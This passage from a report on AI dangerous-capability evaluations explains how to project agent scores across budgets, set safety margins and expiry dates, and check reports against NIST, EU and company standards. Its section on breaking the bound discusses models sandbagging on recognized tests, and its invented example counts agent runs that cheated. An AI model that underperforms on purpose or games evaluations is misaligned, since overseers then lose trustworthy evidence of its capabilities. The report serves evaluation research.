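The team should then check whether the score has stopped rising, using the slope and the count of late successes described earlier. On cyber tasks, the score is often still rising, as it was in most of McFadyen and colleagues' curves. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compared attack and defence by cost, also found that success on Cybench's hacking challenges rose steadily with spending. On defensive investigations, however, the strongest models were close to their best scores after about 20 tool calls.

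As explained earlier, even a flat curve doesn't establish an upper bound on capability. McFadyen and colleagues present their results as a lower bound because they deliberately kept their techniques simple.

Outside evaluators often can't test with anything close to the deployer's budget. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they may have days instead of weeks, and that they often share one rate-limited connection to the model. Attackers who use the model after release have no such deadline. Evaluators should report how much of the deployer's budget they used, since the bound is a projection beyond that point.

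### Projecting beyond the largest test

Suppose the evaluators in the invented example have 200 small break-in tasks. The agent solves 24 (12%) with a budget of $10 per task and 40 (20%) with $100. Testing all 200 at the deployer's limit of $1,000 per task could cost $200,000, so the evaluators project the score instead. If the next tenfold increase in budget adds another 8 points, the score will be 28%. The 95% interval is about 20% to 36%, based on the choice of tasks and the number of late successes.

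That interval assumes the curve stays straight on a logarithmic scale. It could flatten, or steepen if the extra money gets the agent past an obstacle that stops it on many tasks. Evaluators can check the assumption on earlier models by predicting their $1,000 scores from their results up to $100. If they have 19 such forecasts, a new one has a 1-in-20 chance of being too low by more than any of them, provided the new model behaves like the old ones. But newer models often make better use of large budgets, so the past errors may understate the error for a new model.

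Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a more formal method on chatbots in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may check a few hundred requests before release, while users send billions. The method estimates how likely the model is to give a dangerous answer to each tested request, then uses the highest estimates to predict the worst case among many more requests.

Let Q(n) be the probability of a dangerous answer for the riskiest 1 in n requests. The method assumes that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in n. For example, if Q(100) is 1 in 10,000 and Q(1,000) is 1 in 1,000, −ln Q(n) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which means it is multiplied by 0.75. Another tenfold increase takes it to 5.18, which gives about 1 in 180 for Q(10,000), and the next gives about 1 in 49 for Q(100,000). In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten riskiest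 requests in the test.

They also calculated the total risk from sending each of n requests once. If request i has probability p_i, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

This can be high even if every p_i is low.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That may be accurate enough for deciding where to look for problems, but with a forecast of 2%, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, underestimated it 72% of the time, so evaluators who extrapolate from typical attacks will tend to miss the worst ones.

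The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, but Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries adapt. It would also be expensive to apply to agents. In most of their experiments, the researchers could calculate the probability of a particular answer directly, whereas agents have to be run many times. At $10 per run, 100 runs on each of 1,000 tasks would cost $1 million.

Their forecasts used Claude models from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of forecasts for the dangerous capabilities of 2026 agents. Evaluators who rely on such forecasts should therefore report their own past forecasting errors.

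Cerruti wants safety evaluations to report risk at several levels of attacker effort and to state the conditions under which each claim of safety holds. That fits Brown's proposal, mentioned in the first section, to account for realistic high-compute use. A report that followed both would give the measured scores at $10 and $100 and a clearly labeled projection at $1,000.

### Adding a margin and an expiry date

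The projection covers a larger budget but not a better scaffold. To allow for that, evaluators can use the gains from having a second team try to improve on the first, as described in the previous section. Suppose earlier trials on similar models found gains of up to 10 points. The invented bound is then:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Measured at $100 per task | 20% |
| Projected for $1,000 | 28% |
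| Upper end of the projection | 36% |
| With 10 points for better elicitation | 46% |
| Danger threshold | 50% |

The safety margin is the 30 points between the measured score and the threshold. Subtracting 16 points for the larger budget and 10 for better elicitation leaves 4. Adding the two allowances assumes that they don't affect each other. But a better scaffold may also make later spending more productive, for instance by keeping notes that stop the agent from repeating failed approaches. The combined gain could then exceed 26 points.

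The bound also needs an expiry date, because $1,000 may soon buy more. The curve's slope is uncertain but could plausibly be 12 points per tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, a price cut of about 54% would raise the bound by the 4 points that separate it from the threshold. An 80% cut, like the one OpenAI made to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, would add about 8 points and push the bound over the threshold in a day. Evaluators should list events that end the bound early, such as a price cut of more than half, a much better public scaffold, new fine-tuning access or a leak of the weights.

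*When does capability elicitation bound risk* recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation as conditions change. This works if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back when the bound expires, so the first evaluation has to allow for every improvement people might make for as long as anyone keeps a copy. *The Elicitation Game* notes that latent capabilities have sometimes come to light long after a model's release. A margin based on two weeks of work by a second team is therefore too small for an open-weight model.

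### What can break the bound

Every calculation so far assumes that the model is trying to succeed. A model that recognizes a dangerous-capability test might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The 100 failures would then provide almost no evidence about what the model can do, because they would all result from the same decision to fail.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* suggests that a sandbagging model may score below the trend set by earlier models, or fail easy tasks while solving harder ones. If it holds back on only a few tasks, the failures stand out, but if it holds back on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. The paper doubts that the models of its time could sandbag selectively, but that is weak reassurance now. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that models were increasingly cheating and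 learning to recognize evaluations. A model that recognizes a test could fail it on purpose, though it won't necessarily do so.

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can remove sandbagging if the model also holds back on the training tasks. But suppose a developer randomly splits ten tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model sandbags on only one. If that task ends up in the test set, the training doesn't correct the sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart add that people can't supply training examples for attacks that no human has discovered. They consider risks from a model acting on its own much harder to bound than risks from misuse, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

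Capability can also jump suddenly, even if the agent isn't deceiving testers. If an attack has ten steps and the agent completes each one 70% of the time, it will complete all ten in only 2.8% of attempts. Testers who run 100 attempts would have about a 6% chance of seeing no successes. If a better scaffold raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the agent will complete the attack 35% of the time. Testers who measure each step separately can anticipate this jump. However, Barnett and Thiergart warn that the easier capabilities testers use as warning signs may appear only shortly before the dangerous one, or at the same time.

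The tasks may also be unlike real attacks. A practice network without defenders makes attacks look too easy, while a narrow set of tasks may leave out the method an attacker would choose. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* includes one contributor's suggestion for a rough way to allow for messy real-world work. Testers would assume that better elicitation could make a model do as well on other tasks as it does on the kinds used in its training. In the invented example, if the agent solved 60% of well-defined hacking challenges, this assumption would put the upper bound above the 50% threshold. This is a cautious way to set a margin, but it can't account for kinds of attack that nobody thought to test.

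Human help can also raise capability above a stated bound. Wei and colleagues excluded it to isolate what the model contributed, but the deployer in the example has three people and a month. Those people could choose the targets, read the failed runs and take over when the agent gets stuck, so a score from an agent working alone isn't an upper bound on what the group can do. Evaluators can give people with similar skills the model and the same budget, and compare them with a similar group working without the model. If they can't, they should state that the bound applies only to an unassisted agent.

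### Wording the three kinds of claim

A measured floor reports what happened. A conditional ceiling is an estimate for a named deployer, while an unconditional ceiling would cover everyone, permanently. For the invented example, they could read:

| Claim | Sample wording | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Measured floor | "With up to $100 per task, the agent solved 40 of 200 break-in tasks. The score was still rising, so it can do at least this well on these tasks." | Valid successes and a description of the set-up |
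| Conditional ceiling | "We estimate that an unassisted agent, run by a group with public access to this model, published tools and $1,000 per task, would solve at most 46% of tasks like these. We tested up to $100 per task without refusals and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. The estimate expires in three months, or earlier if the price halves, a much better scaffold appears, or fine-tuning or the weights become available." | A named deployer, strong elicitation, a tested projection, a margin and an expiry date |
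| Unconditional ceiling | "Nobody will ever be able to use this model to break into a company network." | A proof that covers every budget, scaffold and modification |

The conditional ceiling of 46% includes a projection that uses a 95% interval, but the ceiling itself isn't a 95% bound, because the 10 points for better elicitation come from a few earlier trials and the check for underperformance depends on judgement. The report should give each part separately, so that a reader who thinks a new scaffold could add 20 points instead of 10 can work out a ceiling of 56% and conclude that the model needs stronger safeguards.

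Testing can't establish an unconditional upper bound on capability, but reports can imply one with phrases such as "the model lacks this capability". After 100 failures, testers could instead write: "The agent failed in all 100 attempts with this scaffold at $10 per attempt. If the attempts were independent, its chance of success per attempt under these conditions is at most 3%, with 95% confidence. An attacker who made 50 such attempts could still have up to a 78% chance of succeeding at least once."

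## Checking a report against existing standards

Governments, researchers and AI companies have published guidance on how to test models and report the results. Most of it is voluntary, and it is much more detailed about how to run a good test than about what someone with a larger budget could achieve.

### The NIST draft

On 30 January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a first public draft of AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST took comments until 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft in July, and no final version seems to have appeared since. CAISI, the NIST centre responsible for the draft, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation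 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The comment on the draft from researchers at Princeton University addresses each of its practices in turn. The draft has four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test), cost control and performance optimization (its term for elicitation). Under the draft, evaluators should document their settings, consider publishing results for each task as well as averages, and qualify their claims. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case instead of the average.

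As the section on elicitation explained, comparability and performance optimization can conflict, so a report that follows the draft should state which took priority.

Besides repeated runs, the Princeton researchers want claims to distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises the problem of non-technical readers, because evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer is unlikely to notice that a score was still rising at the token limit unless this is stated in the report.

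NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. They don't directly measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In November 2026, NIST announced a separate draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), with comments open until 22 February. The previous section suggested an uplift test for groups of people working with an agent.

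### What the EU Code asks of its signatories

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) carries more legal weight. It is the safety chapter of a code for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The European Commission calls the code a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The chapter applies only to the few developers with the most advanced models. Developers that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act.

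Appendix 3 of the Code, which covers model evaluations, requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The techniques must minimize the risk of missing a capability and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. Signatories must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users are likely to have. Meeting both requirements may take two set-ups. If customers will use a plain command-line scaffold but a criminal group could build something better, the developer should test the model with both.

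The appendix lists changes to inference compute, scaffolding and fine-tuning only as examples of elicitation techniques, so a signatory could choose others. But evaluation teams must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as engineers to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. These are minimum requirements because of how the Code defines "including".

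Teams also need enough time to do evaluations, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Signatories must give outside evaluators adequate time too. If Axios is right that outside testers may get days instead of weeks, some evaluations get far less than 20 business days, although Axios was describing the field in general, not only signatories.

The appendix doesn't specify how much money or skill a misuse actor has. Signatories describe the actors in their own risk scenarios, and a scenario about an amateur sets a much lower standard than one about organized crime. The Code is more specific about attacks on the developers. Its glossary describes outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

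Suppose the evaluators in the previous section's invented break-in test had chosen that group as the attacker, and the group spent a tenth of its money running a model against one target. It would be spending roughly a thousand times the $100 per task at which the evaluators' data stop. The choice of attacker can therefore matter more than any detail of the test, and a developer can comply with the appendix while choosing a weak attacker.

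Appendix 3 doesn't call for scores at more than one budget, a record of tuning effort or a stated ceiling. One score from a well-tuned agent at a high budget could satisfy its rule on elicitation. The glossary does suggest, as evidence of rigour, rerunning tests under different conditions, which could include different budgets.

It also suggests keeping test data out of training by using separate sets of tasks and respecting canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that mark a file as test material. These measures stop a model from learning the answers, but an engineer can still tune a scaffold on the test tasks.

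Signatories to the Code must bring in outside evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. To qualify for that second exception, the model must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A model could qualify wrongly if the benchmarks use small token budgets. AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets, so two models could tie at 2.5 million tokens but score very differently at 50 million. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty, and testing both models at a high budget would show how wide it needs to be.

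The public may see less than the regulator. Signatories send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, but they don't have to publish a version of it for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

### Three voluntary checklists

STREAM, published in 2025, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in the documents that companies release with their models. It was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and includes a three-page template. It is meant to give outsiders enough detail, including how testers elicited the model's capabilities, to judge how rigorous a test was. Cyber evaluators could use the template but would have to add items that matter more for agents, such as token limits and retry rules.

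*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is mainly for checking the benchmark itself. It covers whether solving a task requires the capability being tested, whether a pass from the grader means the agent solved the task, and what the benchmark's makers disclose. The paper reports that τ-bench counted empty replies as successes on some tasks. Testers should use the checklist before they spend money on a capability curve, because a larger budget can't correct a faulty grader.

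METR's 2024 example protocol is a worked procedure for testing agents for dangerous autonomous capabilities. It goes with the elicitation guidelines described earlier. For agent evaluations, the International Network's guide refers readers to METR's protocol and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

AI companies also make commitments about testing in their safety frameworks. In 2025, four of them described elicitation as follows:

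| Company | Commitment on elicitation in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get from the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses |
| Anthropic | Give researchers enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers |
| Google DeepMind | Add scaffolding so that tests cover the systems people are likely to build with the model |
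| Meta | Prepare the test version with the tools and scaffolding that a threat actor might use |

OpenAI's framework also treated any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. That agrees with the previous section, but the framework didn't specify how far above the measured score the company should set its estimate. None of the four commitments gives the attacker's budget in dollars, hours or attempts, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has kept them. Companies also revise these documents, so a reviewer needs the version that applied when the company tested the model.

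*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the part closest to the subject here. This suggests that companies can't fix their weaknesses in measurement just by copying each other.

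The scores measure what companies commit to in their documents, and a company could test more or less carefully than its framework requires. The standard may also be too strict for such a young field, as the researchers partly acknowledge. But their main criticism doesn't depend on the exact scores. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave important decisions to the company, and no company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some commitments also became weaker between versions without a clear explanation.

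Flexible wording is reasonable in one respect, because nobody knows which elicitation techniques will matter in a year. But the wording now has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes a firm promise more valuable to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to write promises they can't clearly break.

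### What the instruments leave to the tester

The table shows where these documents come closest to each item a report by budget needs, and what the testers still have to add.

| Item | Closest existing guidance | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Budget curve | EU Code: enough compute for long runs and repeats | Scores at several budgets, and the slope at the highest |
| Cost | NIST draft: control costs when designing the test | Tokens and dollars per task, with the date of the prices |
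| Scaffold | EU Code: match the scaffolds and tools of likely users. NIST draft: document the settings | Retry rules, context policy and a digest of the environment image |
| Elicitation effort | EU Code: match misuse actors. STREAM: describe the elicitation | Hours, number of configurations and gain per round |
| Held-out tasks | METR: separate development and test tasks. Agentic Benchmark Checklist: prevent contamination, for example with a private test set | How much the test tasks differ from the development tasks |
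| Upper bound | OpenAI's 2025 framework: treat elicited results as a lower bound | A named deployer, a projection, a margin and an expiry date |

The additions for cost and scaffold take little work because the testing software can record most of them automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi single out one change in their audit, the digest. An upper bound takes much more work, and it is where a company has the strongest reason to be vague.

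### How recent reports measure up

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight companies' practices with the EU Code's rule on elicitation. One entry lists flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and pass@5 results in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These practices are better than testing one attempt at one budget, but five attempts cover only an attacker who gives up quickly. An agent with a 3% chance of success per attempt, as in the previous section, would succeed within five attempts only 14% of the time.

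Three results from 2026, all from organizations other than the model's developer, show how much disclosure still varies.

ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra does well on most rows of the table. It gives the scaffold, reasoning setting and cost for every score, and the games were unpublished. But the reasoning setting doesn't set a budget, and with the Provider Adapter the run with no reasoning cost more than the run at the max setting. So the results don't show what Astra would have scored for half the money. They also can't show how much work OpenAI had put into the context features that raised the score. Neither gap matters much for estimating the highest score the agent can reach, since it had almost reached the maximum, but both matter to a buyer with less to spend.

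METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually transparent about how the result changes depending on how cheating is counted, but a reader still can't tell how long a task Sol could complete without cheating.

The same report shows how hard it can be to apply the EU Code's definition of an independent evaluator. The Code requires the evaluator to be free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions". METR reached its own conclusions, so on a narrow reading it was independent. But OpenAI had the right to approve the post, so the public might never have learned some of those conclusions.

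The third result comes from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. FedScoop reports that Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. Experts wrote the questions, and Scale withholds the data so that models can't learn the answers in training. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

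These percentages don't show how long the models could think, how many attempts they had or whether better elicitation would have raised the 67%. They also don't measure uplift, although Scale's research lead says it was one of the things the team wanted to study. A novice with a search engine might already find many of the same answers, so Scale would need a comparison group of novices working without a model to measure uplift.

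### A minimum report for an invented cyber evaluation

The report below uses the invented break-in tasks from the previous section. It should fit on one page, with the scaffold's settings and the results for each task in an appendix.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An unassisted agent, run by the group described below, would solve at most 46% of tasks like these. The danger threshold is 50% |
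| Deployer | Three people who can install published hacking tools but not write their own; one month; $1,000 of model use per target; public paid service; unlimited retries on a practice copy |
| Model | Model X, version of 1 September, without refusals; high reasoning setting; runs from 14 to 25 September |
| Tasks | 200 break-ins to small practice networks without defenders; none played a part in development |
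| Scaffold | Version 2.3, with prompt hash and image digest; summarizes the record at 130,000 tokens; no sub-agents; no internet access |
| Attempts | One run per task; the agent can see whether it got in |
| Results | 12% at $10 per task (24 tasks; 95% interval 8% to 17%); 17.5% at $50 (35 tasks); 20% at $100 (40 tasks; 15% to 26%) |
| Slope | Five successes after $50, or about 8 points per tenfold increase; the score was still rising |
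| Cost | $12,410 for 6.2 billion tokens at September prices; $62 per task; $310 per success |
| Failed runs | 98 reached the cap, 58 gave up and 4 cheated, which counts as failure; no crashes or refusals |
| Elicitation | Two engineers, 120 hours; 20 configurations on 50 other tasks at $10 each; best score after 5, 10, 15 and 20 configurations: 12%, 14%, 16%, 18% |
| Remaining failures | In a random sample of 50 failed runs, 31 misjudged the network, 12 lost a password when the scaffold summarized the record and 7 had other causes |
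| Ceiling | 28% projected for $1,000, with an interval of 20% to 36%; plus 10 points for better elicitation, based on earlier trials |
| Underperformance | The score fits the trend of earlier models, and the agent failed no easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind |
| Expiry | Three months, or earlier if the price halves, a much better scaffold appears, or fine-tuning or the weights become available |
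| Review | An outside assessor read the sample of failed runs; the company could remove trade secrets but not conclusions |

### What a reviewer should ask

A complete report can still support its claim badly, and this one has several weaknesses that a reviewer could find from the table alone.

1. **Does the test match the deployer?** The group can retry on a practice copy, but the testers made only one run per task. Ten runs of $100 might solve more tasks than one run of $1,000, as short runs often did in AISI's experiment. The testers should try both on a sample of tasks.
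2. **Where does the $1,000 come from?** If the group could raise more, the ceiling would be too low. At 8 points per tenfold increase, a limit of $10,000 would raise it to 54%, even if the uncertainty in the projection grew no larger.
3. **How much do the counting rules matter?** Very little here. Counting the four cheating runs as successes would raise the score from 20% to 22%. The reviewer should still read those runs for signs of hacking skill.
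4. **Did tuning help?** The chosen configuration scored 18% on the development tasks and 12% on the test tasks, both at $10. If all 20 configurations had a true score of 12% and their results were independent, the best would score about 21% by luck. The log is therefore no evidence that 120 hours of work improved the agent.
5. **Has the projection worked before?** The testers should show what the same method predicted for earlier models at $1,000 and what those models went on to score. Without that record, the interval covers only the uncertainty that the testers knew how to calculate.
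6. **Who will notice when the estimate expires?** Somebody has to watch prices and new scaffolds, and have the authority to order another test.
7. **Could someone easily fix the remaining failures?** This is the most serious problem in the example. In 12 of the 50 failed runs the reviewers read, the agent had found a password and the scaffold's summary left it out. An attacker could probably fix that in an afternoon by saving passwords to a file.

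If the sample is typical, lost passwords played a part in about 38 of the 160 failures. If the agent could solve half of those tasks with a better summary, the score at $100 would rise from 20% to about 29.5%, which uses up nearly all of the 10 points the testers had set aside for better elicitation. If they kept those 10 points for improvements nobody has thought of yet, the ceiling would rise to about 55%, above the danger threshold. The reviewer should send the report back and ask the testers to fix the summaries and rerun all 200 tasks, not only the failures.
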